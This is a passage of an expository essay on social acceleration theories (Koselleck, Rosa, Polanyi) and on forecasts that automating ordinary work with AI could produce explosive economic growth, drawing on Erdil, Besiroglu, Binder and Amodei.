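### When experience stopped being a guide

Adams complained that one generation could no longer teach the next. The German historian Reinhart Koselleck made this idea more precise in *Futures Past* (1979). He distinguished the "space of experience", which is what people have lived through or learned from others, from the "horizon of expectation", which is what they think may come. For most farming families in earlier centuries, the two nearly matched. A grandfather's knowledge of soil, weather and landlords was a good guide to what his grandchildren would face.

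Koselleck argued that people's expectations of the future diverged from their past experience between about 1750 and 1850, a period of transition that he called the *Sattelzeit*, or saddle period. Most of his evidence comes from the history of words, especially German ones. "Revolution" once suggested a return to an earlier state, as when a planet completes its orbit, but came to mean a break into an unknown future. Writers who had told separate histories of kings or cities began to speak of "history" as a single process. The old saying that history is life's teacher became much less convincing, because people no longer thought the future was likely to repeat the past.

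Educated people felt history speeding up before most of the material change arrived, which is hard to explain if machines caused the feeling. Technological capability rose only slowly before 1870, and in 1800 most Europeans still farmed much as their grandparents had. The French Revolution is an obvious reason for the feeling, because it abolished in a few years institutions that had lasted for centuries, and steam power played little part in this. A sense of acceleration may also be a poor measure of how much ordinary life is changing. Koselleck's evidence comes from people who wrote books, so it doesn't show how far a ploughman in 1800 shared their feelings.

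In his bestseller *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler argued that the speed of change could make people ill. He used the title phrase for the distress caused by too much change in too short a time, and compared it to the culture shock of a traveller who can't go home. He divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of 62 years. People spent about 650 of these in caves, had writing for only the last 70, and developed most of their everyday goods during the 800th.

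Toffler based the medical part of his argument on work by the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who gave points to events such as bereavement, divorce or a new job and found that people with high scores fell ill more often. But bereavement and divorce are personal events that happen in slowly changing societies too, so the research doesn't show that people fall ill because their whole society is changing. Life expectancy in rich countries has also risen by several years since Toffler wrote.

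The philosopher Hermann Lübbe made a more careful claim about a "contraction of the present", which the sociologist Hartmut Rosa adopts as a definition in *What is Social Acceleration*. In this sense, the past is whatever no longer holds, the future is whatever doesn't hold yet, and the present is the stretch of time over which people can still rely on what they have learned. Its length varies by area of life, since a way of ploughing may stay valid for centuries and a way of writing software for a few years. A person loses their way in a society, in this fairly precise sense, when the present in which they learned to live has ended in most areas of life at once.

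### Rosa's three kinds of acceleration

Rosa developed the fullest theory of this kind. He and the political scientist William Scheuerman also edited a collection, *High-Speed Society*, and placed Adams's chapter first among its classic texts. Rosa defines acceleration as an increase in quantity per unit of time and distinguishes three kinds, which he thinks most writers confuse.

| Kind | What increases per unit of time | Examples |
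|---|---|---|
| Technical acceleration | The results of deliberate processes such as transport, communication and production | Top travel speeds up about a hundredfold since before industry; communication up about ten-millionfold in the twentieth century, on one estimate |
| Acceleration of social change | Changes in habits, relationships and institutions | More jobs in a working life, more partners in a lifetime |
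| Acceleration of the pace of life | Things a person does or experiences | Shorter meals, fewer breaks, several tasks at once |

Faster technology ought to slow the pace of life. If machines do a job faster and people want no more of it than before, people gain free time. The total time spent on a task is the quantity divided by the speed, so it rises only if the quantity grows faster than the speed. In Rosa's example, if an e-mail takes half as long to write as a letter, but people write four times as many e-mails as they wrote letters, they spend twice as long on correspondence. The technology allowed this increase but didn't compel it, so something else must explain why people took on more.

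He finds the same pattern in the home. In a 1975 survey of 2,406 Americans, owners of dishwashers spent one minute a day more at home than people without them, owners of washing machines spent four minutes more, and owners of vacuum cleaners spent one minute less. These figures are limited evidence, because families with small children are more likely to buy a washing machine and also have more washing. But they do suggest that the appliances did not save the large amounts of time people might have expected. Similarly, cars led people to travel further or more often rather than spend less time on the road.

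Rosa explains the extra activity with a loop, which the sociologist Carrigan (2014) summarises as a "circle of acceleration". New technology changes how people work, shop and keep in touch. When such changes come faster, skills and contacts go out of date sooner, and people try to do more in a day so as not to fall behind. They then run short of time and want faster technology, which restarts the loop. In a summary of the book, Rosa compares this to standing on "slipping slopes", where the ground is moving. Three outside forces, which he calls motors, keep the circle going. The first is economic competition, in which saving time saves money. The second is the modern belief that a good life contains as many experiences as possible. The third is the division of society into specialised systems, such as law and science, each of which keeps producing more for the others to deal with.

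Rosa's circle resembles Good's intelligence explosion because each round prepares the next, but people take part in every round. They have 24 hours in a day and need years to raise children or learn a profession, so the circle can't run at the speed of machines. A self-reinforcing circle can also settle down if each round adds less than the one before. Rosa gives no equation or quantities that would show whether social acceleration does this.

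### Change within a single generation

The part of the theory most relevant to unrecognisable societies concerns the length of a human life. In *Terrorists and high-speed surfers*, Rosa (2011) argues that change has crossed two thresholds. He uses family and work to show this because sociologists broadly agree that they are basic structures.

| Period | Family | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Early modern society | The household outlasts its members, perhaps for centuries | A son inherits his father's work |
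| "Classical" modernity | A couple founds a family that disperses after their death | Children choose their own work, usually once |
| Late modernity | Divorce and remarriage give one person several family cycles | One person has several occupations |

Before the first threshold, children could live by what their parents taught them. After it, they had to find their own way, but what they learned when young lasted for life. After the second, people's knowledge goes out of date while they still need it. Rosa thinks this makes it hard to maintain a stable identity, since people can no longer say once and for all what they do, whom they live with and what they believe. In *on social acceleration*, the blogger ayjay (2019) adds that people now find it normal to see who they were five years ago as a stranger. He also quotes Rosa, who doubts how much of this kind of change a society can undergo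 and still hand down its way of life (cultural reproduction).

If Rosa is right about the second threshold, a society could become unrecognisable to its middle-aged members while output grows at an ordinary 2% a year. The growth figures don't support a claim this strong. But the table describes ideal types, and real families were less stable than the first row suggests. In the seventeenth century, early death and remarriage broke up many households, and many young people left home to work as servants.

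### Speeding up while nothing basic changes

Rosa doesn't claim that everything goes faster. He sorts the exceptions into five groups:

- natural limits, such as the time a body needs to heal
- places and communities that acceleration has passed by, such as the Amish
- unwanted side effects, such as traffic jams
- deliberate slowing down, whether as protest or as rest before more work
- a hardening of society's deeper structures

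Rosa regards most of these as leftovers of acceleration, reactions to it or aids to it, so they don't balance it. Some slow institutions even made acceleration possible, because people built railways and planned careers in the expectation that contract law, schooling and the working week would stay much the same for decades. Lübbe made a similar point about culture, arguing that a society that changes quickly depends all the more on a few things that do not. Rosa worries that acceleration is now wearing away the stable institutions it needed.

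Hartmut Rosa's fifth form of social inertia differs from the others because he thinks it is part of acceleration itself. Products, jobs and political slogans may replace one another ever more quickly while the underlying order stays fixed and people lose any sense that history is going somewhere. He calls this condition "frenetic standstill".

Fast change makes a society unrecognisable only if enough of it adds up in one direction, as it did when most of South Korea's farming population moved to the towns. Rosa cites the sociologist Richard Sennett's figure that educated Americans typically change employer eleven times in forty years, but they may do much the same work each time. Similarly, someone who takes a hundred steps, each in a random direction, typically ends up only about ten steps from where they started. If frenetic standstill describes the rich countries well, a visitor from thirty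 years earlier would find new devices and new words but would soon cope.

The historian Zoltán Boldizsár Simon also distinguishes change that continues a history from change that breaks with it. In *History in Times of Unprecedented Change* (2019), he describes ordinary historical change as a series of states through which one subject passes. A historian can tell how a nation industrialised or a people won the vote as one story because the nation or the people is there throughout. In what he calls unprecedented change, something new appears that is not a later stage of anything before it, and it cuts people off from the past. One of his main examples is the technological singularity, after which people would no longer be the ones shaping events.

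Simon's distinction separates a fast transformation from a singularity without measuring speed. The Meiji reforms were very quick but still belong to the history of Japan, whereas a machine takeover would be a break even if it took a century. But the result depends on how broadly the historian defines the subject. In a history of intelligence on Earth, superhuman machines would be only the next stage. Adams was inconsistent on this point. He described the movement from 1200 to 1900 as an unbroken sequence, although Engelsberg Ideas relates that the dynamos in Chicago had struck him as a "rupture of historical sequence".

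### Whether the pace has measurably risen

Rosa concedes that there is no agreed way to measure the speed of social change. He quotes the social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who called the problem unsolved, and cites the historian Peter Laslett, who distinguished nineteen types of social change but had to rely on impressions to judge whether they were speeding up.

The most striking figures he repeats are about how quickly inventions spread. Radio took 38 years to reach 50 million listeners, television took 13, and the internet took barely four to reach 50 million connections. Much of this difference comes from the starting dates. Radio's 38 years are counted from its invention, while the internet's four are right only if counted from the early 1990s, when the public began to use it. Counted from 1969, when engineers connected the first computers of its forerunner, the ARPANET, the internet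 took about a quarter of a century to reach 50 million users. Fifty million people were also nearly half the population of the United States in 1920 but less than a fifth in 1995. After these corrections, the internet probably still spread faster than radio, but much less than ten times as fast.

Figures on work and family don't show a steady acceleration either. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median American employee had been with their employer for 3.5 years in 1983 and 3.9 years in 2024. Tenure fell among middle-aged men, which may be why lifelong jobs seem to have vanished, but it stayed level or rose among women. The American divorce rate rose steeply until about 1980 and has since fallen by around half, partly because fewer people marry. Rosa's second threshold fits the years from 1960 to 1980 well but the decades since rather poorly.

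The evidence on whether daily life has sped up is mixed. The economists Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst found that Americans had several more hours of leisure a week in 2003 than in 1965, yet over much the same period more people told surveys that they felt rushed. Rosa replies that time budgets miss how people fit more into each hour, for instance by cooking and cleaning at once. He may be right, though this also makes his claim harder to refute. Film of public places in Boston, New York and Philadelphia provides more direct evidence. Researchers found that pedestrians walked about 15% faster around 2010 than around 1980, and that fewer of them lingered. The change is real but modest for thirty years in which the personal computer and the mobile phone arrived.

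Judy Wajcman, a sociologist of technology, argues in *Pressed for Time* (2015) that general theories of acceleration overlook who is short of time. Parents in couples where both work long hours are rushed, as are many single mothers, while other people have time to spare. In her account, the cause is often how households divide work and care, and a single force running through all of modern society explains little of the rush. Others question the theory's moral side. As Zantvoort notes, Rosa traces alienation, burnout and failing political institutions to the single process of acceleration. Vandenberghe (2023), in a critical study of Rosa's work, suggests turning to Charles Taylor's moral and political philosophy to understand it. If so, Rosa's theory is partly a judgement about how people ought to live, which better measurements would not prove or disprove.

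### Polanyi and the rate of adjustment

The speed of change may matter less than how far it outpaces people's ability to adjust. Karl Polanyi argued this in *The Great Transformation* (1944), using the enclosures of Tudor England as his example. Landlords fenced off open fields and commons and turned ploughland into sheep pasture. Enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as unenclosed land, and the wool trade eventually provided new work. But pasture needed far fewer workers than ploughland, so families lost their homes and livelihoods well before they could get the new jobs.

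Polanyi thought the Tudor and early Stuart laws against enclosure served their purpose by slowing it down. Many later historians judged them a failure because kings passed such laws for a century and a half without ever stopping enclosure. Polanyi argued that the slower pace gave the dispossessed time to find other work, so a change that might have ruined the country did only as much harm as it could bear. He wrote that people often can't choose the direction of change but may be able to choose its rate.

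Polanyi's principle is sounder than his example of enclosure. Later estimates suggest that landlords enclosed only a few per cent of England's land in the sixteenth century, so the process may have been slow for reasons that had little to do with the Crown. The rate of adjustment is also hard to measure beforehand, and inferring it from the suffering afterwards is circular. But his comparison does depend on something that can be checked, such as how many years pass between the loss of an old job and the arrival of a new one that the same person could get.

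A 2023 essay from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, applies the same idea to whole countries. It argues that a society can "overdose on progress", citing the Russian Revolution and the Nazi rise to power as cases in which rapid modernisation overwhelmed the social order. Speed can't be the whole explanation, because both countries had also been through a catastrophic war, and South Korea later changed much faster than either without a comparable collapse. The essay doesn't recommend slowing progress, on the grounds that people can't and that the wealth from industry paid for the reforms that eventually made factories less brutal. Polanyi would have agreed that this wealth paid for the reforms, but disputed that people can't slow progress.

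Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, expects the adjustment to go well. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he writes that people can adapt to almost anything and will "assimilate new tools quickly", just as they changed jobs after the industrial revolution. He also writes that wonders become routine and then expected. The essay is about superintelligence, so it describes a singularity in the full sense, but its claim about adaptation would matter just as much without one. Rosa's history of the railway supports this claim to some extent. Early passengers felt ill from watching the landscape rush by and feared that the human body could not stand such speeds, but within a few decades people had learned to gaze into the distance and enjoy the view.

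Nate Silver doubts that the change would be gentle, because he expects its political effects to be profound and hard to predict. The industrial precedent supports him more than it supports Altman. People found new work in the nineteenth century, but many handloom weavers never recovered their incomes, and the period also brought mass unrest and the revolutions of 1848. The blogger thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects to the word "anything", arguing that people can't adapt to what kills them or takes away the resources they live on, or compete with something sufficiently more capable than they are. That objection is strongest if machines become superhuman. Without a singularity, Silver's is more serious, because it requires only that many people lose their place faster than they can find another.

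Altman has given two different reasons for calm. In the essay, technological progress keeps accelerating and people keep up with it. In a later interview, reported in NE Herald's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says AI will reshape jobs*, he said that change "won't be as fast as some people in society predict". *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from the economic newsletter Faster, Please!, also leans towards a gentle outcome because important technologies have usually taken a long time to raise productivity. This second reason is much safer, but it depends on change not being fast, so it fails if the essay is right about the speed. Altman seems to feel this difficulty himself, as *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried* (Fore, 2025) reports that he told a television audience in December 2025 that the "rate of change" worried him.

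## The view that automating ordinary work would be enough

Rosa's circle of acceleration can go only as fast as the people in it. Machines that did ordinary work would remove that limit on production, even if they never designed better machines. Several writers on AI and growth think such machines could transform society within years or decades, with research playing only a small part.

### Why ordinary work may matter more than research

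Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made this case in 2025 in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They were answering the heads of several AI companies, who expect AI to change the world mainly through research and development (R&D). They began by examining how much R&D contributes to growth now.

American output per worker grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. About 0.8 percentage points of that came from producing more with the same labour and capital, which economists call total factor productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 points to privately funded R&D, and Erdil and Barnett use a separate estimate to add another 0.2 for public research.

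| Source of growth in US output per worker | Points a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| R&D, private and public | 0.4 | about 20% |
| Other productivity gains, such as better management, learning by doing and the spread of know-how | 0.4 | about 20% |
| More capital per worker, with some smaller items | 1.1 | about 60% |

Increasing labour by 1% raises output by about 0.6%, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that increasing R&D by 1% raises it by about a fifth as much. Americans also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in R&D, so an AI system that can do both has a much bigger market outside R&D. Companies also have less incentive to use it for R&D, because most of the benefit of a discovery goes to people other than the firm that paid for it.

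One objection is that these figures undercount research. Erdil and Barnett reply that productivity varies between countries and periods for too many other reasons for R&D to explain most of it. Even if R&D explained all of it, they add, the best-known estimates would give R&D an elasticity of about 0.3, half that of labour. But growth theory suggests an undercount that this reply does not address. Much of the capital in the table's last row consists of machines that somebody had to invent, and without better techniques the gains from giving each worker more equipment would run out. In the standard model of long-run growth, a productivity gain of 0.4 points leads to enough extra investment to raise output per worker by 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67 points. R&D would then account for about 35% of growth, which is well above 20% but still less than half.

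Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will take over research before it takes over ordinary jobs. They went through 14 tasks that a US government survey lists for medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six, including only one of the five most important. The other eight involve work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. An AI system that could do a researcher's whole job could therefore do most other jobs too, and would probably have taken over many of them by then.

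Events since then fit this order only partly. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, and that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs for long-open problems in mathematics. But he compares an AI agent running a small shop to a child with a lemonade stand. So far, AI seems to be better at abstract reasoning than at running a shop. This makes it less likely that ordinary jobs will be automated before computer-based research, though it doesn't refute Erdil and Barnett, whose claim is about a researcher's whole job.

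They expect what they call a "general automation explosion", in which AI would take over more and more kinds of work, the larger economy would reinvest its output, and growth might eventually reach ten times today's rate or more. They think a loop in which AI improves only its own software would probably fizzle out. Most people would see the change coming, because several waves of automation would displace many workers before growth took off.

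### From more workers to explosive growth

An elasticity of 0.6 is not enough for an explosion. If the number of workers doubles and the amount of capital stays the same, output rises by only about half, and ten times as many workers produce only about four times as much. Capital has to grow too. If both double, output should at least double, because firms can build copies of the factories they already have. Clancy and Besiroglu explain that it should more than double, because a bigger economy also produces more ideas, and any number of people can use the same idea at once.

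Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed the arguments for and against growth of at least 30% a year. They give three arguments in favour, and the first relies on these extra ideas. They write output as

Y = A × K^β

where K is capital, now including machines that work without people, A is the level of technique, and β measures how much output rises with K. Growth speeds up over time if β plus the return to research is more than 1. An estimate for the US economy puts the return to research at 0.32, so any β above 0.68 is enough. Growth would therefore be super-exponential even if 1% more capital added only 0.7% to output.

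That argument still needs research. Their second one assumes no new techniques at all, so it fits the view in this section better. People save a share s of output and spend it on ordinary capital and on AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth then exceeds 30% a year if the cost of one AI worker is no more than

s^(10/7) × $150,000

At a savings rate of 20%, which is normal in Western countries, the limit is about $15,000. At 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached, it is about $40,000.

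Their central estimate of the actual cost is also about $15,000, so the argument only just works. That estimate is based on 2023 chip prices and a very uncertain guess at how much computing a human brain does. If the brain does ten times as much, each AI worker costs $150,000 and people would have to save their entire income. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, which would offset a tenfold increase in a little over eight years. But the calculation leaves out the cost of robots, and the required savings rate doubles if machines wear out quickly.

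The third argument, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider their weakest, is about partial automation. If machines did nine-tenths of all tasks at almost no cost and people did the rest, the freed labour and equipment could move to the remaining tasks, giving each ten times as much of both. With a middling estimate of how easily one task can replace another, total output would rise 100-fold. Even this would count as explosive growth if it happened within about 18 years, the time a 100-fold rise takes at 30% a year. But the calculation treats the automated tasks as practically free, and Erdil and Besiroglu thought that all the world's computers could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, the two camps disagree largely because economists think such leftover tasks, or weak links, hold back growth much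 more than the optimists think they do.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against much confidence in that number because the models are being applied far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

### How fast an economy could copy itself

Binder, who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), avoids many of these problems by counting physical goods. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, by which he means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He also assumes that nobody invents anything else and that AI does not improve itself.

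His data are input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this kind of table in the 1930s. An entry for aluminium smelting might give the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Other tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. According to Binder, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

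One can use such tables to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Von Neumann, whose talk of an "essential singularity" Ulam recorded, worked out how to do this. His method is the main tool for arguing that a transformation could happen without a singularity.

The idea is easiest to see in an economy with a single good, an all-purpose machine that builds more machines like itself. Each year, machines worth 1 produce new machines worth 0.8, and 0.1 of the old stock wears out. If the owners reinvest a share s of the new machines, the stock grows at a rate of 0.8 × s − 0.1 a year.

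| Share reinvested | New machines | Worn out | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0.10 | 70% | 1.3 years |
| Half | 0.40 | 0.10 | 30% | 2.6 years |
| A fifth | 0.16 | 0.10 | 6% | 12 years |

This can't happen today because the machines need people to run them. If the number of machines doubles but the number of workers doesn't change, each machine has half as many people to run it. With a labour elasticity of 0.6, the yearly output of a machine worth 1 would fall from 0.8 to about 0.53. At 0.5, reinvesting a fifth of output only replaces what wears out, so growth stops. Even an economy that reinvested everything would eventually stop growing. In real economies, new techniques and a growing population keep growth going, but slowly. If the machines could also build their own operators, each one would go on producing 0.8 however many there were.

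With many goods, each industry must produce enough to supply the others, replace worn-out equipment and build new capacity:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of industries' outputs and g is the growth rate. For each unit of output, A gives the materials an industry uses up, D the replacements it needs, and B the equipment it needs. Extra steel is useless without the machine tools to shape it, so the economy grows fastest when industries produce in the right proportions and all grow at the same rate. The value of g at those proportions is the maximum growth rate.

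In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of technical posts, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double in about a year. His analysis covers 398 industries and uses American production methods from 2017. Machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to 17%, and construction from under 5% to almost 20%. Making robots would account for only 1.4%.

The table gives doubling times in years, calculated from his growth rates. Each row adds one more drag to those above it.

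| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do now | Plants run round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| The cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Doubled costs for mining and fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consuming part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The last row comes from a standard model of how people weigh consumption now against consumption later. In his article, Binder makes the simpler assumption that half of output is reinvested, and gets a doubling time of 20 months. The longest doubling time in the table, three years, means growth of about 26% a year, which is slightly below the usual threshold for explosive growth but more than ten times the rate in rich countries today.

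All of this describes an economy that has already reorganised. Today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them, and Binder estimates that it would take several years to double production overall. Electricity generation would be among the slowest parts to grow because power stations need so much capital. It would double in about four years and again in the next two. During those first years, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive and factories might employ more people than before.

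### Delays, minerals and oil

Steel in a half-built factory produces nothing. The faster the economy grows, the more this waiting costs, which in turn slows growth. In the simplified case in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where all capital takes a time τ to come into use, the growth rate must satisfy

g = a × e^(−gτ)

where a is the rate without any delay. If a is 0.79 a year, as in Binder's round-the-clock case with robots and computing paid for, a delay of six months stretches the doubling time from about 10 months to 14, and a delay of two years stretches it to 22. Construction delays therefore slow the process without stopping it.

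Binder assumes that factories can be built quickly. Most take one or two years, but Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, and he thinks robot crews could work at least as fast. He also halves the construction time because the last materials arrive shortly before a factory opens. This is reasonable for ordinary factories, but less clearly so for the plants that make the most advanced chips. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought chip production might well be the main bottleneck because it is very complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are too small a part of the total to hold it back, but conceded that the problem might not show up in his tables because chips are counted within a larger industry.

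Minerals matter less than one might expect, because mining is only about 1% of output. Copper is the metal Binder worries about most. Mined ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today, and an economy ten times today's size would need ore with about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take hundreds of times as much energy. Before that point, manufacturers could switch many uses to aluminium, which is far more plentiful but conducts less well for its thickness. In his series, Binder finds that poorer ores would lengthen the doubling time by only about a week for the first few doublings.

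Oil is a bigger problem, because building four times today's stock of capital with today's methods would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning so much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. If the economy ran on clean power instead, the doubling time in the round-the-clock case would rise from about 0.9 years to 1.5 with solar or 1.4 with nuclear, before any allowance for delays or consumption. The solar figure assumes four hours of battery storage. A reader objected that this is nowhere near enough for reliable power, and Binder agreed, so 1.5 years is too optimistic.

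Other assumptions make his estimates too low. Firms in 2017 chose their methods for a world of expensive workers and cheap loans, and they paid for offices and driver's cabs that robots don't need. After adjusting for these differences, without adding any new technology, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. Part of the gain comes from going back to old methods. He finds that the American economy of 1947, with free labour, could have copied itself more than twice as fast as the economy of 2017, because manufacturers have since replaced workers with equipment. When labour costs almost nothing, an old-fashioned steel mill that uses more labour and less machinery is the better investment. These estimates are much rougher than the yearly doubling, because they extrapolate from small changes in wages to a near-total collapse in the price of labour.

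### Whether robots are the hard part

Binder expects robots to follow quickly once AGI exists, because an AI system that could do every remote job would already have mastered spatial reasoning and real-time control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have long done skilled work through machines, including surgery and undersea construction. He thinks robots have lacked only a good enough controller. He also thinks a humanoid robot made in the same numbers as cars should cost tens of thousands of dollars. A $30,000 robot that works day and night in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

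Cheap robots are less certain than this suggests. In his technical series, Binder puts the current price of a humanoid robot in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. He also tests a case where robots and computing both cost ten times his central estimate, which for robots would be close to today's prices. With plants run as they are now, the economy's doubling time then rises from 1.2 years to 2.1. That is hard to reconcile with his article, which states that a tenfold increase in cost would not affect the growth rate significantly. But an economy that doubles every two years would still be unlike any in history, so the price of robots doesn't settle whether automating ordinary work would be enough.

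A more serious doubt is whether robots would be skilful enough. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, also expect automated factories that build more automated factories, but they think cognitive work will be automated first, because physical tasks are more varied, data about them is expensive to collect, and robotics has been improving more slowly than AI. They expect AI to direct human workers at first, with fully automated physical labour coming later, when machines already think much better than they do now. That order makes a transformation without a singularity less likely, because it leaves time for an intelligence explosion before physical labour is fully automated. Binder's argument avoids this problem only because he assumes that AI stops improving.

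### Whether owners would reinvest and governments would allow it

The share of output that people reinvest affects the result more than ore or oil does. In the one-good example, growth falls from 70% a year to 6% when the share falls from 100% to 20%, which is roughly what Americans now set aside. Binder expects the share to rise because anyone who reinvested less would fall behind competitors. If two countries of equal size could each grow at his maximum rate, but one reinvested everything and the other only half, the first would be producing about twice as much after two years.

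One sceptical reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day, since people now make things only because someone at the end of the chain wants them. Another replied that an arms race has no upper limit. That may be true, but it turns a forecast about economics into one about politics. *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (Barkan, 2024) gives another reason for caution. In its model economy, a new technology lets capital work without labour, and higher productivity can then reduce output. Binder's method finds the fastest growth that is physically possible and can't show whether markets would produce it.

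A middle course seems plausible, since China has invested more than two-fifths of its output for most of this century, without AGI and with only ordinary international rivalry. Investing two-fifths of its output, the one-good economy would grow by 22% a year and double every three and a half years. People could consume more every year while the economy grew about twice as fast as South Korea's did in its boom decades.

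Regulation could also block explosive growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu think this unlikely, because countries would have to coordinate for decades while giving up enormous wealth and military strength. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which spread despite treaties, rather than to nuclear power, which many countries restricted. Their historical example is Britain, which tried to keep its industrial techniques at home by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. People smuggled out both from the 1780s to the 1840s, until Parliament abandoned the bans. Binder argues similarly that if one state refused the robots, the factories would be built in a neighboring state.

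These precedents show that a country can't easily stop its rivals from industrialising, but they are weaker evidence on whether industrialisation can be delayed. An industrial explosion needs mines, power lines and huge factories, and local governments already know how to obstruct all of these. The summary of an interview with Binder in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* claims roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation, perhaps because American firms in 2017 already worked under many rules. But his fastest estimates leave out all the time that permits take. A decade of disputes over planning permission would not prevent the transformation, but it could easily mean that some people die before it happens.

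### Amodei's compressed century

Erdil and Barnett set out to answer Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, among others. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei describes AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expects it to do research. He thinks a handful of discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, account for most progress in biology, and that scientists could have made many of them much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took about 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei argues that more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

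He therefore expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of such AI, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". Doctors could prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, most cancers would disappear, and people might live to 150. He rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, because cells grow at their own speed, experiments often have to wait for the results of earlier ones, some data do not exist yet, and clinical trials and laws take time. He is open to a thousand years of progress in ten years but very sceptical of a hundred years in one.

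Amodei's view differs from Erdil and Barnett's partly because he focuses on what would most improve people's lives rather than on economic output. He mentions robotics, manufacturing and energy but sets them aside for this reason. A cure for Alzheimer's disease might barely raise output per worker, though it would mean more to most families than a year's economic growth. Medicine could also make a society unrecognisable while output grew at an ordinary pace. If people lived to 150, pensions, inheritance, marriage and the idea of a career would all have to change.

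However, the compressed century is a doubtful example of change without a singularity, because it is driven by greater-than-human intelligence, which was Vinge's condition for a singularity. It falls short of a full singularity only because old ways of thinking about the future still work, since Amodei makes his forecast by asking what human scientists would have achieved in a century. The broad-automation view is the better test of whether society could be transformed without a singularity, because it needs machines only as capable as ordinary workers.

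### What people would notice

If an economy grew enormously using only the technology of 2017, its shops would sell products already familiar to people in 2017. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a related objection, that more AI workers might only produce more of the same things, as a larger population would, without making anyone's life much better. They answer that raising everyone to the living standards of their country's richest residents would multiply output many times over and require no inventions. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and thinks this is possible within a decade or so of full automation.

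Work and government would change more than the goods. Most adults now organise their lives around a job, and most states fund themselves by taxing what people earn. States have also needed their citizens as soldiers, and Binder thinks this dependence has helped to keep rulers accountable. He warns that if robots replaced workers and soldiers, every state could become like those that live off oil and can ignore their people. Norway has kept its government accountable despite its oil wealth, but it had been a democracy for decades before it found any oil. The balance of power between countries would also shift. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production, and a small country with many robots could outgun a large one without them.

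This society would be unrecognisable by the definition used here, even if every object in it were familiar. A person from before the change would know how to use the kitchen, but would not understand how people earned a living or why the government should listen to them.

### How much depends on AGI

Binder counts all his dates from the arrival of AGI. He wrote in August 2026 that current systems are not close to it, and that his own attempts to automate his job had failed. He adds that nobody knows whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050. In his technical series, he writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, which "may be right, but it is a claim about technology rather than economics". The person who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum thought his analyses show that an industrial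 explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems fair, since input-output tables don't show when machines will be able to do a plumber's job.

The argument can still hold if AGI can't do a small share of tasks. Binder reasons that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This assumes that they could learn the job and would be willing to do it. The possible growth shrinks quickly as the share of tasks left to people rises. If they still had to do half of all tasks, production could only double. Binder leaves out self-improvement to keep his estimates cautious, but he doesn't predict that it won't happen. He thinks technology would not stay frozen beyond the first few doublings.

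Erdil and Barnett's argument depends less on a single threshold. They expect AI to take over jobs gradually, over several years or even decades, and to be better than people at some tasks and worse at others for a long time. Each wave of automation would disrupt working life even if no other followed. But they too expect growth to accelerate greatly only once machines can do most of what workers do. If automation stopped halfway, jobs might be very different while the economy grew at much the same rate.

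## The view that change will stay gradual

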